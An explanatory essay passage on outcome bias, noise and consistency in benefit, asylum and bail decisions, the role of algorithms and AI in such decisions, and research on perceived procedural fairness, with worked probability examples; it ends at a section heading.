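People often have a good reason to judge a decision by its result, because they don't know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. Their experiments tried to rule this reasoning out by giving participants all the relevant information, but participants might still have suspected that a physician knew more than they did. In another experiment, 40 people rated bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have known more. They still rated winning bets about 10 points higher than losing ones on a scale from −30 to 30.

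Hershey and Baron (1992) criticised other research on judging decisions by their outcomes for failing to show that this practice is a bias. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) replied that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether people are wrong to do it.

Outside a laboratory, the evaluator seldom has all the information. A benefits manager may see a thin file and not know whether the official read the medical reports properly. The outcome then says something about the official, but one outcome says very little. Suppose that careful officials decide 80% of claims correctly and careless ones 70%, and that a new official is equally likely to be either. The manager learns that one of the new official's decisions was wrong. Careless officials are wrong 30% of the time and careful ones 20%, so the probability that this official is careless rises from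 50% to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%

A correct decision would have lowered it to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.8), or about 47%. Neither figure would justify dismissing or promoting anyone.

After a hundred decisions, the manager could call an official careful if at least 75 were correct, but would still misjudge about one official in eight. After a thousand, careful officials will have made about 800 correct decisions and careless ones about 700, and luck will rarely change either total by more than 30. With a threshold of 750, the manager would misjudge fewer than one official in a thousand.

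The calculation assumes that both kinds of official get similar claims. A careful official who handles all the borderline cases will make more mistakes than a careless colleague with easy ones. The calculation also requires knowing which decisions were correct, and an agency may never learn whether the people it refused were entitled to what they claimed. Even a reliable total describes the official's overall record and not any particular decision. An official who was right 800 times may still have decided a claim without reading the medical report.

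### What courts and tribunals may look at

When a decision turns out badly, the law often treats whether the official acted properly and whether the result should stand as separate questions. Suppose the agency refused the invented claim instead, and a scan six months later shows serious damage to the claimant's spine. In judicial review, the court usually wouldn't consider the scan. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a dispute over permission to open a bank, the US Supreme Court held that judges should focus on the record the agency had, not a new one made in court. English judges also look mainly at the material the official had. Courts in both countries make exceptions, for example for evidence that the official was biased, which seldom appears in the file.

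English judges apply similar reasoning when patients sue medical professionals for negligence. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), contaminated anaesthetic had paralysed two men. The contaminant had seeped in through invisible cracks in the glass containers, a danger doctors didn't know about at the time. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". *Trust the process not the product* (2019), from the Colorado Division of Probation Services, likewise advises people who review probation cases to consider what was known at the time before they comment on a decision.

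Appeals on the merits are often more open to new evidence. A British tribunal that hears a benefit appeal can consider the scan, but a 1998 statute bars it from considering circumstances that didn't exist when the agency decided. The scan therefore helps if it shows that the spine was already damaged at that time. If a car crash damaged it after the refusal, the claimant has to make a new claim. In some Australian appeals, the tribunal can also consider later events. In *Shi v Migration Agents Registration Authority* (2008), the High Court held that a tribunal reviewing the cancellation of a migration agent's registration for misconduct could take account of the agent's better conduct since the cancellation. In US disability cases, a court can send a claim back to the agency to consider new evidence if it is material and the claimant had a good reason for not producing it earlier.

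An appeal can give the claimant the right result without implying that the first official decided badly. If a claimant wins because of a new scan, using the appeal result as a label marks the refusal as wrong, although it may have been the best decision on the original file. A system that has to decide on similar files would then lose marks for lacking information that no official could have had. The label is still useful for estimating how many such claimants are entitled, but it's a poor guide to which officials to imitate.

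### Training a machine on results

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different answers, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. Suppose that an agency trains a system on claims that each have a 40% chance of being valid, and deducts three points for a wrongful refusal and one for a wrongful grant. On any single claim, refusing has a 60% chance of earning the better score, although granting loses fewer points on average. Over ten claims, refusing them all still beats granting them all about 17% of the time. Over a thousand, it almost never does. Rewards based on outcomes therefore favour lucky decisions in single cases, and favour sound ones only over many cases and only if the rewards reflect how bad each mistake is.

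Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much luck in outcomes slows learning. Levy trained a small language model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and used a random draw to replace it with 0 or 100, much as a real event either happens or doesn't. The third was rewarded only for setting out its answers correctly. After 512 problems, the first version was right about 75% of the time. The second was right 65% of the time, slightly worse than the 67.5% for the third, whose rewards didn't depend on the true answers.

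Levy thinks that models can learn from outcomes but that true probabilities make training many times faster. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using a reward calculation that other researchers have since linked to overconfidence, and says that this weakens the results for training on outcomes. For real events, Levy used betting market prices in place of the true probabilities and got much better results, but a benefits agency has no such market.

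Another approach is to take some of the luck out of the reward. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) examines AI agents whose tools fail at random, and estimates that luck accounts for 33% to 38% of the reward at the start of training. Giving every attempt at a task the same random faults makes the comparison between attempts fairer, but it didn't improve learning consistently enough to meet the study's own criterion.

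Agents can also learn the wrong lesson without any training, by writing notes for their own later use. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 language models an account of a task in which an agent had picked the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from this. A fresh session of the same model, which could see the full record of both tools, then chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time if it also had the lesson, and 0.4% if it had an irrelevant note instead. Lucky successes with the worse tool had no detectable effect of this kind.

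This looks like outcome bias, but some of it may be reasonable. Most of the effect came from tasks where the record didn't indicate that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have meant that the tool had broken. Three models never chose the worse tool in these conditions, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39% of the time after reading its own lesson. As with the students, knowing the principle helped less than one might hope. Telling the models to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand reduced the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5%.

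### Assessing decisions without an answer key

Some developers of AI agents reward the process instead of the result, which means someone has to choose the criteria for a good process. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes systems that score an agent's work against a rubric, or list of such criteria, because a well-supported forecast may be wrong and a lucky guess correct.

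Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes naming a standard for decisions and measuring how closely an agent's choices follow it. This test needs neither outcomes nor a list of correct answers. Helzner points out that outcomes depend partly on luck, and that such a list is expensive to make and depends on which experts one asks. Helzner's standard is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values its possible results have for the agent, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives that result.

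Real agents do this imperfectly, so the method estimates a sensitivity, α, from many choices. With two options whose expected utilities are V(A) and V(B), the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^(α × V(A)) / [e^(α × V(A)) + e^(α × V(B))]

Utilities run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. Suppose option A has a utility of 0.6 and option B has a utility of 0.5. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random, so it picks A half the time. When α is 20, it picks A about 88% of the time, and when α is 70, it almost always picks A.

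The method has to infer the agent's beliefs and values from the same choices. In simulations where Helzner knew the true figures, the method estimated α well but could hardly separate beliefs from values. For instance, an official who thinks fraud is common and one who thinks it is rare but very harmful may refuse many of the same claims.

Helzner then tried the method on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose which insurance claims to send for investigation and which of several gambles to take, making about 300 choices at each of five temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). In both tasks, GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as the temperature rose. On the gambles, it fell from about 110 at the lowest setting to 52 at the highest. Claude's sensitivity showed no clear trend in either task. But on the insurance claims, the experiment could reliably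 detect only a drop of about half or more, so it may have missed a smaller one.

Helzner warns that α isn't an absolute score for rationality, and uses it only to compare results within the same experimental design. An agency could use it that way to check whether a new setting had made its system more erratic, without waiting years to learn who was entitled. But α tests coherence, so an agent with false beliefs can do well on it. A system that greatly underestimated how likely people with back pain were to be entitled, and consistently refused them, could score highly. To discover that mistake, the agency would still have to find out how many of those people were entitled.

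## Should like cases always get the same decision?

A system that refused everyone with back pain would at least treat them alike, which human officials often fail to do. If two officials get identical copies of the invented claim, one may pay it and the other refuse it. The claimant can then complain about the difference without proving that the refusal was wrong. Agencies have good reasons to avoid such differences, but some ways of removing them make decisions worse.

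### Noise and bias

Daniel Kahneman, Cass Sunstein and Olivier Sibony, a professor of strategy, made these differences the subject of their 2021 book *Noise*. They define noise as "undesirable variability in judgments of the same problem". In an excerpt, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgment to target shooting. A team whose shots land close together but off target is biased, and a team whose shots scatter is noisy. Kahneman explained to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, how the two add up:

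mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose the agency rates disability from 0 to 100, and the right rating for one claimant is 50. Four officials give 30, 30, 50 and 50. Their average is 40, so the bias is −10 and its square is 100. Each rating is 10 away from the average, so the noise is 10 and its square is also 100. The errors are −20, −20, 0 and 0, and the average of their squares is 200, which equals the squared bias plus the squared noise.

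If all four officials gave 40, the noise would disappear and the mean squared error would fall from 200 to 100. The agency could also remove the noise by making everyone copy an official who gave 30, but the mean squared error would then rise to 400. Reducing noise improves accuracy only if it doesn't add too much bias.

An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers, which is useful to an agency that rarely learns who was entitled. In a "noise audit", people who do the same job judge the same cases independently. Kahneman told Nesterak about an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters, who set premiums, to differ by about 10%. The underwriters differed by about 55%.

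*Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, divides noise into two parts. Level noise arises when one person is stricter than another overall. Pattern noise arises when people respond differently to particular kinds of case. For example, one official may doubt claims about back pain and believe claims about depression, while a colleague does the reverse. The two could grant the same share of claims and still disagree about many of them.

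The error equation only works if there is a true value. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* distinguishes predictive judgments, where there is a true value, from evaluative ones, where there isn't. Whether a defendant will miss a court date is a predictive judgment, while the right length of a sentence is largely an evaluative one. An audit can show that judges disagree about a sentence but not that their average is right. Noise is also defined as *undesirable* variation, so someone must first decide which variation is undesirable. Kahneman wouldn't want all film reviewers to agree, and applies the term mainly to organisations that want their members to make consistent judgments.

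### The asylum lottery

Courts rarely run noise audits, but many assign cases to judges at random, which allows a similar comparison. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag studied US asylum decisions, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Random assignment should give judges in the same building equally strong claims on average. The researchers also compared applicants from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombians and another to 88%. In New York, one judge granted it to 5% of Albanians and another, in the same suite of offices, to 96%.

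In Los Angeles, one judge granted asylum to 9% of 117 Chinese applicants and another to 81% of 118, while the court's average was 36%. Chance can't explain gaps this large. If both judges had been as likely to grant asylum as the court's average, chance would rarely have moved either rate more than about nine points from 36%.

The Miami figures also imply a minimum number of mistakes, if each claim has one right answer and both judges received equally strong claims. Suppose 40 in every 100 Colombian applicants deserved asylum. The strict judge then refused at least 35 deserving people per hundred, and the lenient judge granted asylum to at least 48 undeserving ones. That makes at least 83 mistakes in 200 cases, and the minimum would be no lower if a different number had deserved asylum. But we can't tell from the figures which judge made most of the mistakes. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues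 warn that a judge far from the average may be deciding fairly while many other judges are not. US law also leaves judges some discretion over asylum, so part of the gap may be lawful.

Similar gaps persisted for years. TRAC, a research group that analyses government records, gives a range of 2.6% to 92.4% for judges in New York and 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). These ranges cover all nationalities. TRAC also cautions in *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) that some judges now handle specialised caseloads, which makes comparisons less reliable.

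The differences between asylum judges have since shrunk, though hardly in the way reformers wanted. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted only 5.5% of asylum claims in June 2026, compared with over 50% a few years earlier. The Trump administration had dismissed many judges and appointed new ones, and most of the longer-serving judges had also become stricter. With an average of 5.5%, judges who grant at least half of their claims can decide at most about one case in nine. An applicant who would once have won before one judge and lost before another may now lose before both, which is more equal but is an improvement only if the refusal is right.

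### Three meanings of consistency

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, consider whether judges would become more consistent by using programs that predict court decisions. They distinguish three things that people might want:

- Different judges would decide the same case in the same way.
- Judges would decide similar cases in the same way.
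- A gambler who bet on the decisions would do well in the long run.

A court that treats similar cases alike must also decide any one case the same way, whichever judge hears it. The reverse isn't true, because officials might all agree to refuse one claim and pay another that is almost identical. Even if a court treats similar cases alike, its cases may differ so much that a gambler can't predict the results.

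If every judge had to follow the same predictor, they would all decide the same case in the same way. Bex and Prakken reject this requirement because nobody knows whether all the decisions used to train and test the predictor were correct. Once every judge followed it, its measured accuracy would rise to 100%, because it would be predicting decisions it had determined. Lawyers might also come to treat its answers as the law, even where nobody could justify them.

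Suppose that half of an agency's officials pay claims like the invented one, which has a 40% chance of being valid, and half refuse them. If a wrongful refusal is still three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the expected loss over a hundred such claims is 90, compared with 120 if every official refuses and 60 if every official pays. A program that made all the officials decide the same way would remove the noise, but it would make the decisions worse if they all refused and better if they all paid.

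Following one predictor doesn't even guarantee that similar cases get the same decision. Bex and Prakken point out that a program that relies on statistical patterns in text may miss a small difference in wording that matters greatly in law. It could treat "can stand for an hour" and "cannot stand for an hour" as nearly the same, or decide two claims differently because of a detail no lawyer would care about. A threshold also gives similar claims on either side of it different outcomes. If it is 25%, a claimant with a 24% chance of being entitled gets nothing and one with 26% gets the full benefit.

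### The reference-class problem

Judges could instead treat the prediction as advice, but Bex and Prakken think judges would learn very little from it about the case in front of them. In their example, 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If we know only that a man is called Giovanni, we can reasonably put the probability that he is Italian at 80%. If we then learn that he has a Dutch surname, we can no longer rely on that figure.

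The reference-class problem is that everyone belongs to many groups, each with its own statistics, and the statistics alone don't determine which group to use. The smallest group isn't always best, since an agency may have seen only three earlier claimants with the same age, job and injury, too few to give a reliable rate. If a program is right in 80% of the cases where it predicts a refusal, that figure is an average across all those cases. An official who has read the file has more information than the program's prediction, so they can't assume an 80% chance that a sensible colleague would refuse this claim.

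Bex and Prakken conclude that predictions are irrelevant to a judge who aims at justice in the individual case, although a program's explanations might help. This seems too strong, because a group's statistics can still be a good starting point. Suppose that 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian, and that 1% of these Italians have Dutch surnames, compared with 20% of the others. By Bayes's theorem, learning that Giovanni has a Dutch surname lowers the probability that he is Italian from 80% to about 17%. If the starting figure had been 20%, the probability would have fallen to about 1%, so the starting figure still matters after we learn his surname.

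Officials have a harder time combining a prediction with what they know. If the program has already lowered its estimate because of a medical report, an official who lowers it again for the same reason counts the report twice. Officials therefore need to know what the prediction is based on, which supports Bex and Prakken's demand for explanations in legal terms.

### Fewer errors or individual justice?

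Bex and Prakken suppose that researchers have shown that judges make fewer mistakes by always following a predictor than by studying each case. They think the right approach would depend on whether the legal system's main goal is fewer errors in the long run or justice in the individual case. They compare this to a bank loan. The bank wants to limit its total losses, so it can sensibly rely on how often similar customers repay, while the customer wants the bank to consider whatever makes them different. They believe that most legal procedures aim at individual justice, so relying on predictors would require a major change in legal thinking.

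The two aims conflict less than this suggests. Extra information can't increase the expected loss of someone who uses it properly, since they could always ignore it. So considering the individual leads to more errors only if officials use what they learn badly.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims, and 100 of them depend on a fact its program doesn't have, such as the contents of a specialist's letter. The numbers of correct decisions might be as follows.

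| | 900 ordinary claims | 100 unusual claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 765 | 35 | 800 |
| Officials alone | 666 | 84 | 750 |
| Program for ordinary claims, officials for unusual ones | 765 | 84 | 849 |

Given a choice between the program and the officials, a claimant who didn't know which kind of claim they had would prefer the program, which is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the officials. A claimant with a specialist's letter would much prefer the officials. But combining the two works at least as well for both groups as using either alone, so here individual justice requires more information about each case but doesn't lead to more errors.

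The last row assumes that officials can tell which claims are unusual. For every hundred ordinary claims they also decide, about 11 fewer decisions are correct. The combination would still make more correct decisions than the program alone unless officials decided about 445 or more of the 900 ordinary claims. The main drawback is that someone has to read all 1,000 files. A real conflict arises if officials intervene too often, or if the law gives people a right to individual consideration even where it makes decisions less accurate.

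### Rules and discretion

Equal treatment is an old legal ideal. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues quote US Attorney General Robert Jackson, who told Congress in 1940 that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on the judge's personality. They add that people who can predict what a court would do can settle disputes without a trial.

When the law allows only one answer, correct decisions are always consistent, so disagreement between judges matters mainly as evidence of mistakes. When the law allows several answers, equal treatment matters more in its own right. If two burglars with similar crimes and records get one year and seven years in prison, both sentences may be lawful, but the second burglar can still reasonably complain of unequal treatment.

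The opposing value is individual consideration, which is also why courts object to rigid policies. Lawyers often describe the conflict as one between rules, which settle the result in advance, and standards, which leave the decision maker to judge. Harris County in Texas has tried both for people charged with misdemeanours (less serious crimes). Until 2019, magistrates there usually followed a fixed schedule that set bail at $500 and raised it in steps of $500 according to the charges and the person's record. The schedule treated two people with the same charge and record alike, even if one could pay and go home while the other stayed in jail. Those two cases were alike only if wealth should not count as a relevant difference.

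A court-approved settlement changed the system in 2019. Most people charged with misdemeanours now go free automatically, but magistrates hold individual hearings in six categories of case, including domestic violence. To require a payment before release, a magistrate must find "clear and convincing" evidence that the person may flee or is dangerous.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates under the new system. They tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. About 18% of the decisions didn't fit any of the best trees for the magistrate who made them. After the researchers removed those decisions, simple trees matched at least 85% of the rest for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because removing decisions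 that the trees got wrong was bound to improve the match. Before the removal, the best tree's accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99% across magistrates. Still, many magistrates seem to follow something like a rule, as the simple models of English bail decisions also suggested.

But magistrates don't all follow the same rule. When the researchers matched similar cases, most magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 60% to 80% of the time, while different magistrates agreed with each other only about 55% of the time. For defendants aged 24 or under, the decision trees for one pair of magistrates gave different results in 94% of cases. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* notes that two judges who each follow a fixed rule will still produce noise if their rules differ.

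Magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of all cases, and two magistrates who refused that often at random would agree about 71% of the time. It is therefore doubtful that 55% agreement is close to random guessing, as Manchanda and colleagues describe it. Agreement that low suggests that some magistrates were much more lenient than others, or that the matched cases were unlike the rest. The magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat, which could account for part of the disagreement.

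The findings support clearer rules, because magistrates seem to have used their discretion to apply private rules to many defendants instead of considering them individually. But the removed decisions are a reason to keep some discretion. The researchers read 100 of them and traced them all to mistakes on forms, records from outside the county, or details missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. In one, a magistrate released a defendant who explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The researchers treated such decisions as noise in their data, but hearing such explanations is one of the main reasons to hold a hearing. A sensible policy would settle common questions by rule and let magistrates depart from a rule if they state a reason it doesn't cover.

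### Reducing noise

The most drastic remedy for noise is to let an algorithm decide. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) sees great promise in this for government agencies, but warns that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data or the outcome it predicts reflects discrimination. Binding guidelines are a milder remedy, but judges tend to dislike them. US federal sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its level before the guidelines, and that the judges were happier.

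*(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would become more consistent if they reviewed their own judgments. In the study, 643 members of the public estimated the prices of the same 30 New York apartments, then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. The table shows how much closer the estimates moved, on average, to the true price and to the average estimate for the same apartment.

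| How people reviewed their estimates | Closer to the true price | Closer to the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | No significant change | No significant change |
| One at a time, with a computer's estimate | $104,863 | $122,188 |
| In random pairs | No significant change | No significant change |
| In pairs they had ranked differently from most people | $33,132 | $26,486 |
| In the same kind of pairs, with the majority's ranking shown | $28,054 | $26,314 |

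The computer's estimates helped most, but the researchers needed real prices to train the program that made them. To choose the pairs, they needed only other people's opinions about which apartment cost more. A benefits agency could therefore use the pair method without knowing who was entitled. It would show each official two claims that the official had ranked differently from most colleagues and ask the official to look again.

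The method improved accuracy because the majority was usually right about apartments. The program that predicted the majority's rankings matched the true order of prices in 88.5% of pairs. Less accurate advice may not make people more consistent. In a small pilot on predicting reoffending, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave people advice that was right 58% of the time. It had no significant effect on consistency, partly because it led some people to abandon correct answers. They also warn that reducing disagreement can silence minority views. If most of an agency's officials underestimated back pain, reviewing claims in pairs would pressure the few who judged it correctly to agree with the majority.

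## Does it matter whether the people affected find the decision fair?

Claimants never see how consistently an agency's officials decide, but they know whether anyone asked for their side of the story, and this can matter a lot to them. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending smaller car accident claims to quick, informal and non-binding arbitration. According to MacCoun's research review *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), cases then took longer to finish, and private settlements fell from 92% to 45% because many people who would have settled chose a hearing instead. Their most common reason was to tell their side, which both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning or saving money.

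Psychologists of procedural justice study what makes the people affected by a decision see the procedure as fair, and how those people act as a result. The findings are reasonably solid, but it is less clear what an agency should conclude about its decisions when claimants say they were treated fairly.

### What makes a procedure seem fair

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker began this research and published a book on it in 1975. They distinguished decision control, which is power over the result, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments that the decision maker hears. People keep both when they negotiate, but at trial they give up decision control, though their lawyers still choose what to present. Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various disputes and ways of settling them, and a strong majority thought a trial with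 an advocate on each side was the fairest. Later studies found the same in European countries where judges lead the inquiry. Thibaut and Walker proposed that people want process control because it improves their chances of a good result.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure:

- Consistency: it treats different people alike, and doesn't change from one day to the next.
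- Bias suppression: the decision maker has no personal stake or fixed prejudice.
- Accuracy: it relies on good information.
- Correctability: someone can change a wrong decision.
- Representativeness: it takes account of the concerns of the people it affects.
- Ethicality: it respects basic moral standards, for example by avoiding deception.

A lawyer would recognise most of this list, but Leventhal meant it as an account of how people judge procedures.

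The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also care about procedures for a reason unrelated to the result. People infer from how an authority treats them whether it regards them as full members of the group. They therefore notice whether the authority is neutral, trustworthy and respectful. In a study of injury lawsuits, litigants' satisfaction with the outcome depended more on whether they felt treated with dignity than on how long the case took or what it cost them.

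Tyler is best known for claiming that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities enforce it fairly. In a study published in 1990, Tyler surveyed Chicago residents twice. Their views of the police and courts in the first survey predicted their later compliance better than their early compliance predicted their later views, which suggests that the views came first. A larger study of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo found that trust and fair treatment were much more strongly linked to accepting an authority's decision than to complying with it. When trust rose by one standard deviation, acceptance rose by an estimated 0.46 standard deviations and compliance by 0.12. The corresponding figures were 0.32 and 0.06 for fair treatment, and 0.09 and 0.07 for a fair outcome. Tyler and Huo's explanation is that authorities can force people to comply but can't force them to accept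 a decision. MacCoun points out that such studies can't prove causation. People who already respect the courts may be more likely to see their procedures as fair, and the influence probably runs in both directions.

### Voice that comes too late

In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value a hearing only because it might change the result. If so, a hearing that can't change anything should be worthless to them. The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups in a simulated job where the experimenter set their workload. The first group had no chance to comment. The second heard a demanding provisional schedule, gave their opinions, and then got a schedule closer to what they had asked for. The experimenter told the third group that the schedule was final but that he would still welcome their views. He listened, then calmly repeated the original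 decision.

Students who spoke before the decision, when they could still change it, thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke after a decision they knew was final still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, and they also felt they had more control, although they had none. Lind and colleagues saw the danger that an authority could expect an even better response if it hid the fact that its decision was final.

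The effect has limits. Linda Skitka and a colleague gave people independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, and those people considered a conviction unfair even if the trial had been fair. Due process affected participants' views only when the case was ambiguous. Most benefit claims are ambiguous to outsiders, but a claimant who can't stand for ten minutes may be as sure of the right decision as Skitka's participants were of the defendant's innocence.

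### Humans, algorithms and both

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested how perceived fairness changes when a government uses algorithms. They recruited 1,598 people in the US through an online marketplace. Everyone read about three kinds of decision: where to send police patrols, whom a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each person saw only one of four procedures for making these decisions. In the first, a human decided alone. In the second, an algorithm assessed the case and a human always made another assessment before deciding. In the third, the human usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes examined the case. In the fourth, the algorithm decided and nobody could override it. Participants rated the procedure they saw from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) without learning the results.

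| Procedure | Policing | School | Refugees | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, and a human always checks | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and a human sometimes checks | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Overall, people rated the human 0.25 points above the algorithm for fairness. Occasional human checks closed about 80% of that gap, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. People thought an algorithm that a human always checked was fairer than a human alone. But the gap varied widely by setting. In policing there was no gap, perhaps because Americans distrust police officers. In school admissions it was 0.45 points, and occasional checks closed only about a third of it.

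These differences are all small, and every procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked how accurate each procedure seemed. People preferred constant human checking largely because they expected it to be more accurate. They thought the algorithm was about as accurate as the human, so accuracy didn't explain their dislike of it.

Explanations make a bigger difference than human checks to how fair people find a decision, at least in Germany. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a Max Planck Institute working paper later published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, surveyed 4,250 people chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. The participants read letters about an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Each letter either was signed by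 an official or said that the decision was fully automated. The letters also gave different amounts of explanation. In the daycare case, some just refused the place. Others added that the agency had followed the applicable regulations, which doesn't explain the refusal, or set out the general criteria. The most specific letters gave the criteria and either the cause of the refusal (the chosen centres were full) or what would have changed it (applying to centres further away).

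The next table shows how much each kind of reason raised perceived fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave none.

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "We followed the regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and the cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

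When the letters gave specific reasons, the gap between ratings of human and automated decisions shrank to about 0.2 points, less than half its size with the other letters. People rated an automated decision with specific reasons about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reasons. German law does nearly the opposite by exempting some automated decisions from its general duty to give reasons.

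More recent experiments have mostly found that people are wary of machines deciding alone. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions narrowed when a human consulted an algorithm but kept the final say. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 participants considered a legal decision less fair if they believed an AI had made it, but saw little difference between a human judge and a human working with AI. Respondents to the survey in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) rated the fairness of AI recommendations at an average of 2.92 out of 5, just below the midpoint.

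By contrast, an older survey, *Who is the fairest of them all?* (Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, 2020), found that most of 958 Dutch adults expected AI to be fairer than human decision makers. The survey asked about decisions in general, and people may feel differently when they picture a judge sentencing someone.

People in these studies read about a machine instead of dealing with one. This is a serious limitation now that language models can ask a claimant questions, reply politely and write a specific reason for every refusal at almost no cost. These features raise perceived fairness, so the gap might be much smaller for a current model than for the silent "algorithm" in the experiments.

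### Evidence, effect or ingredient

People who say that perceived fairness matters may mean that it is evidence of a good decision, a useful effect of one, or part of what makes a decision good.

Perceived fairness, when used as evidence, resembles what a computer scientist would call a proxy. Thibaut and Walker's theory gives some reason to trust it, since on their account people like procedures they expect to produce fair results. But those expectations can be wrong. In Thibaut and Walker's experiments, people thought a contest between advocates was fairer than an inquiry by a neutral investigator, although the advocates produced a more slanted set of facts. Claimants are better witnesses to how an agency treated them. If many of them report that nobody looked at their medical letters, the agency has a specific claim to check, which a low average rating wouldn't provide.

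Tyler and other psychologists who study compliance mainly treat perceived fairness as a useful effect, as do many court managers. A white paper in the American Judges Association journal's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* called procedural fairness "a key ingredient in public satisfaction". Perceived fairness can save money. Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 workers who had lost their jobs and found that the workers' view of how the employer handled the dismissal predicted lawsuits better than the sum they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal.

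Lawyers are the most likely to treat fair procedure as part of a good decision, and Dhami, who wants decision research to take justice seriously, does the same in psychology. But Mashaw and Solum defend people's dignity and their chance to take part, not their belief that they had one. There is also a democratic argument for counting the belief itself. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that a democratic government should respond to its citizens' preferences about procedures as well as their other preferences. An agency would then have a reason to choose the more popular of two sound procedures, but hardly a reason to choose a popular one that gets more claims wrong. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012) similarly argues that in the uncommon cases where a criminal justice system can't seem both fair in its procedures and just in its results, it should put the results first.

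*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers chose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers varied its other features at random. Offering an appeal to a human made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. An option to have a human decide from the start raised that likelihood by 13 points, an independent audit for bias by 7, and giving a human the final say by 27. This last effect was about as large as that of cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, although in some of these systems the human chose only among applicants who had already passed the AI's screening.

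Qualified applicants are three times as likely to need an appeal when a system wrongly rejects 30% of them as when it wrongly rejects 10%. If people valued appeals only for correcting errors, they should have valued them more in the worse systems, but the value they placed on appeals hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value procedure partly for its own sake, but acknowledge that applicants might instead have doubted that appeals would work in a bad system. The same pattern would also appear if people counted each system's attractive features without working out how one affected another.

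### The objection from placation

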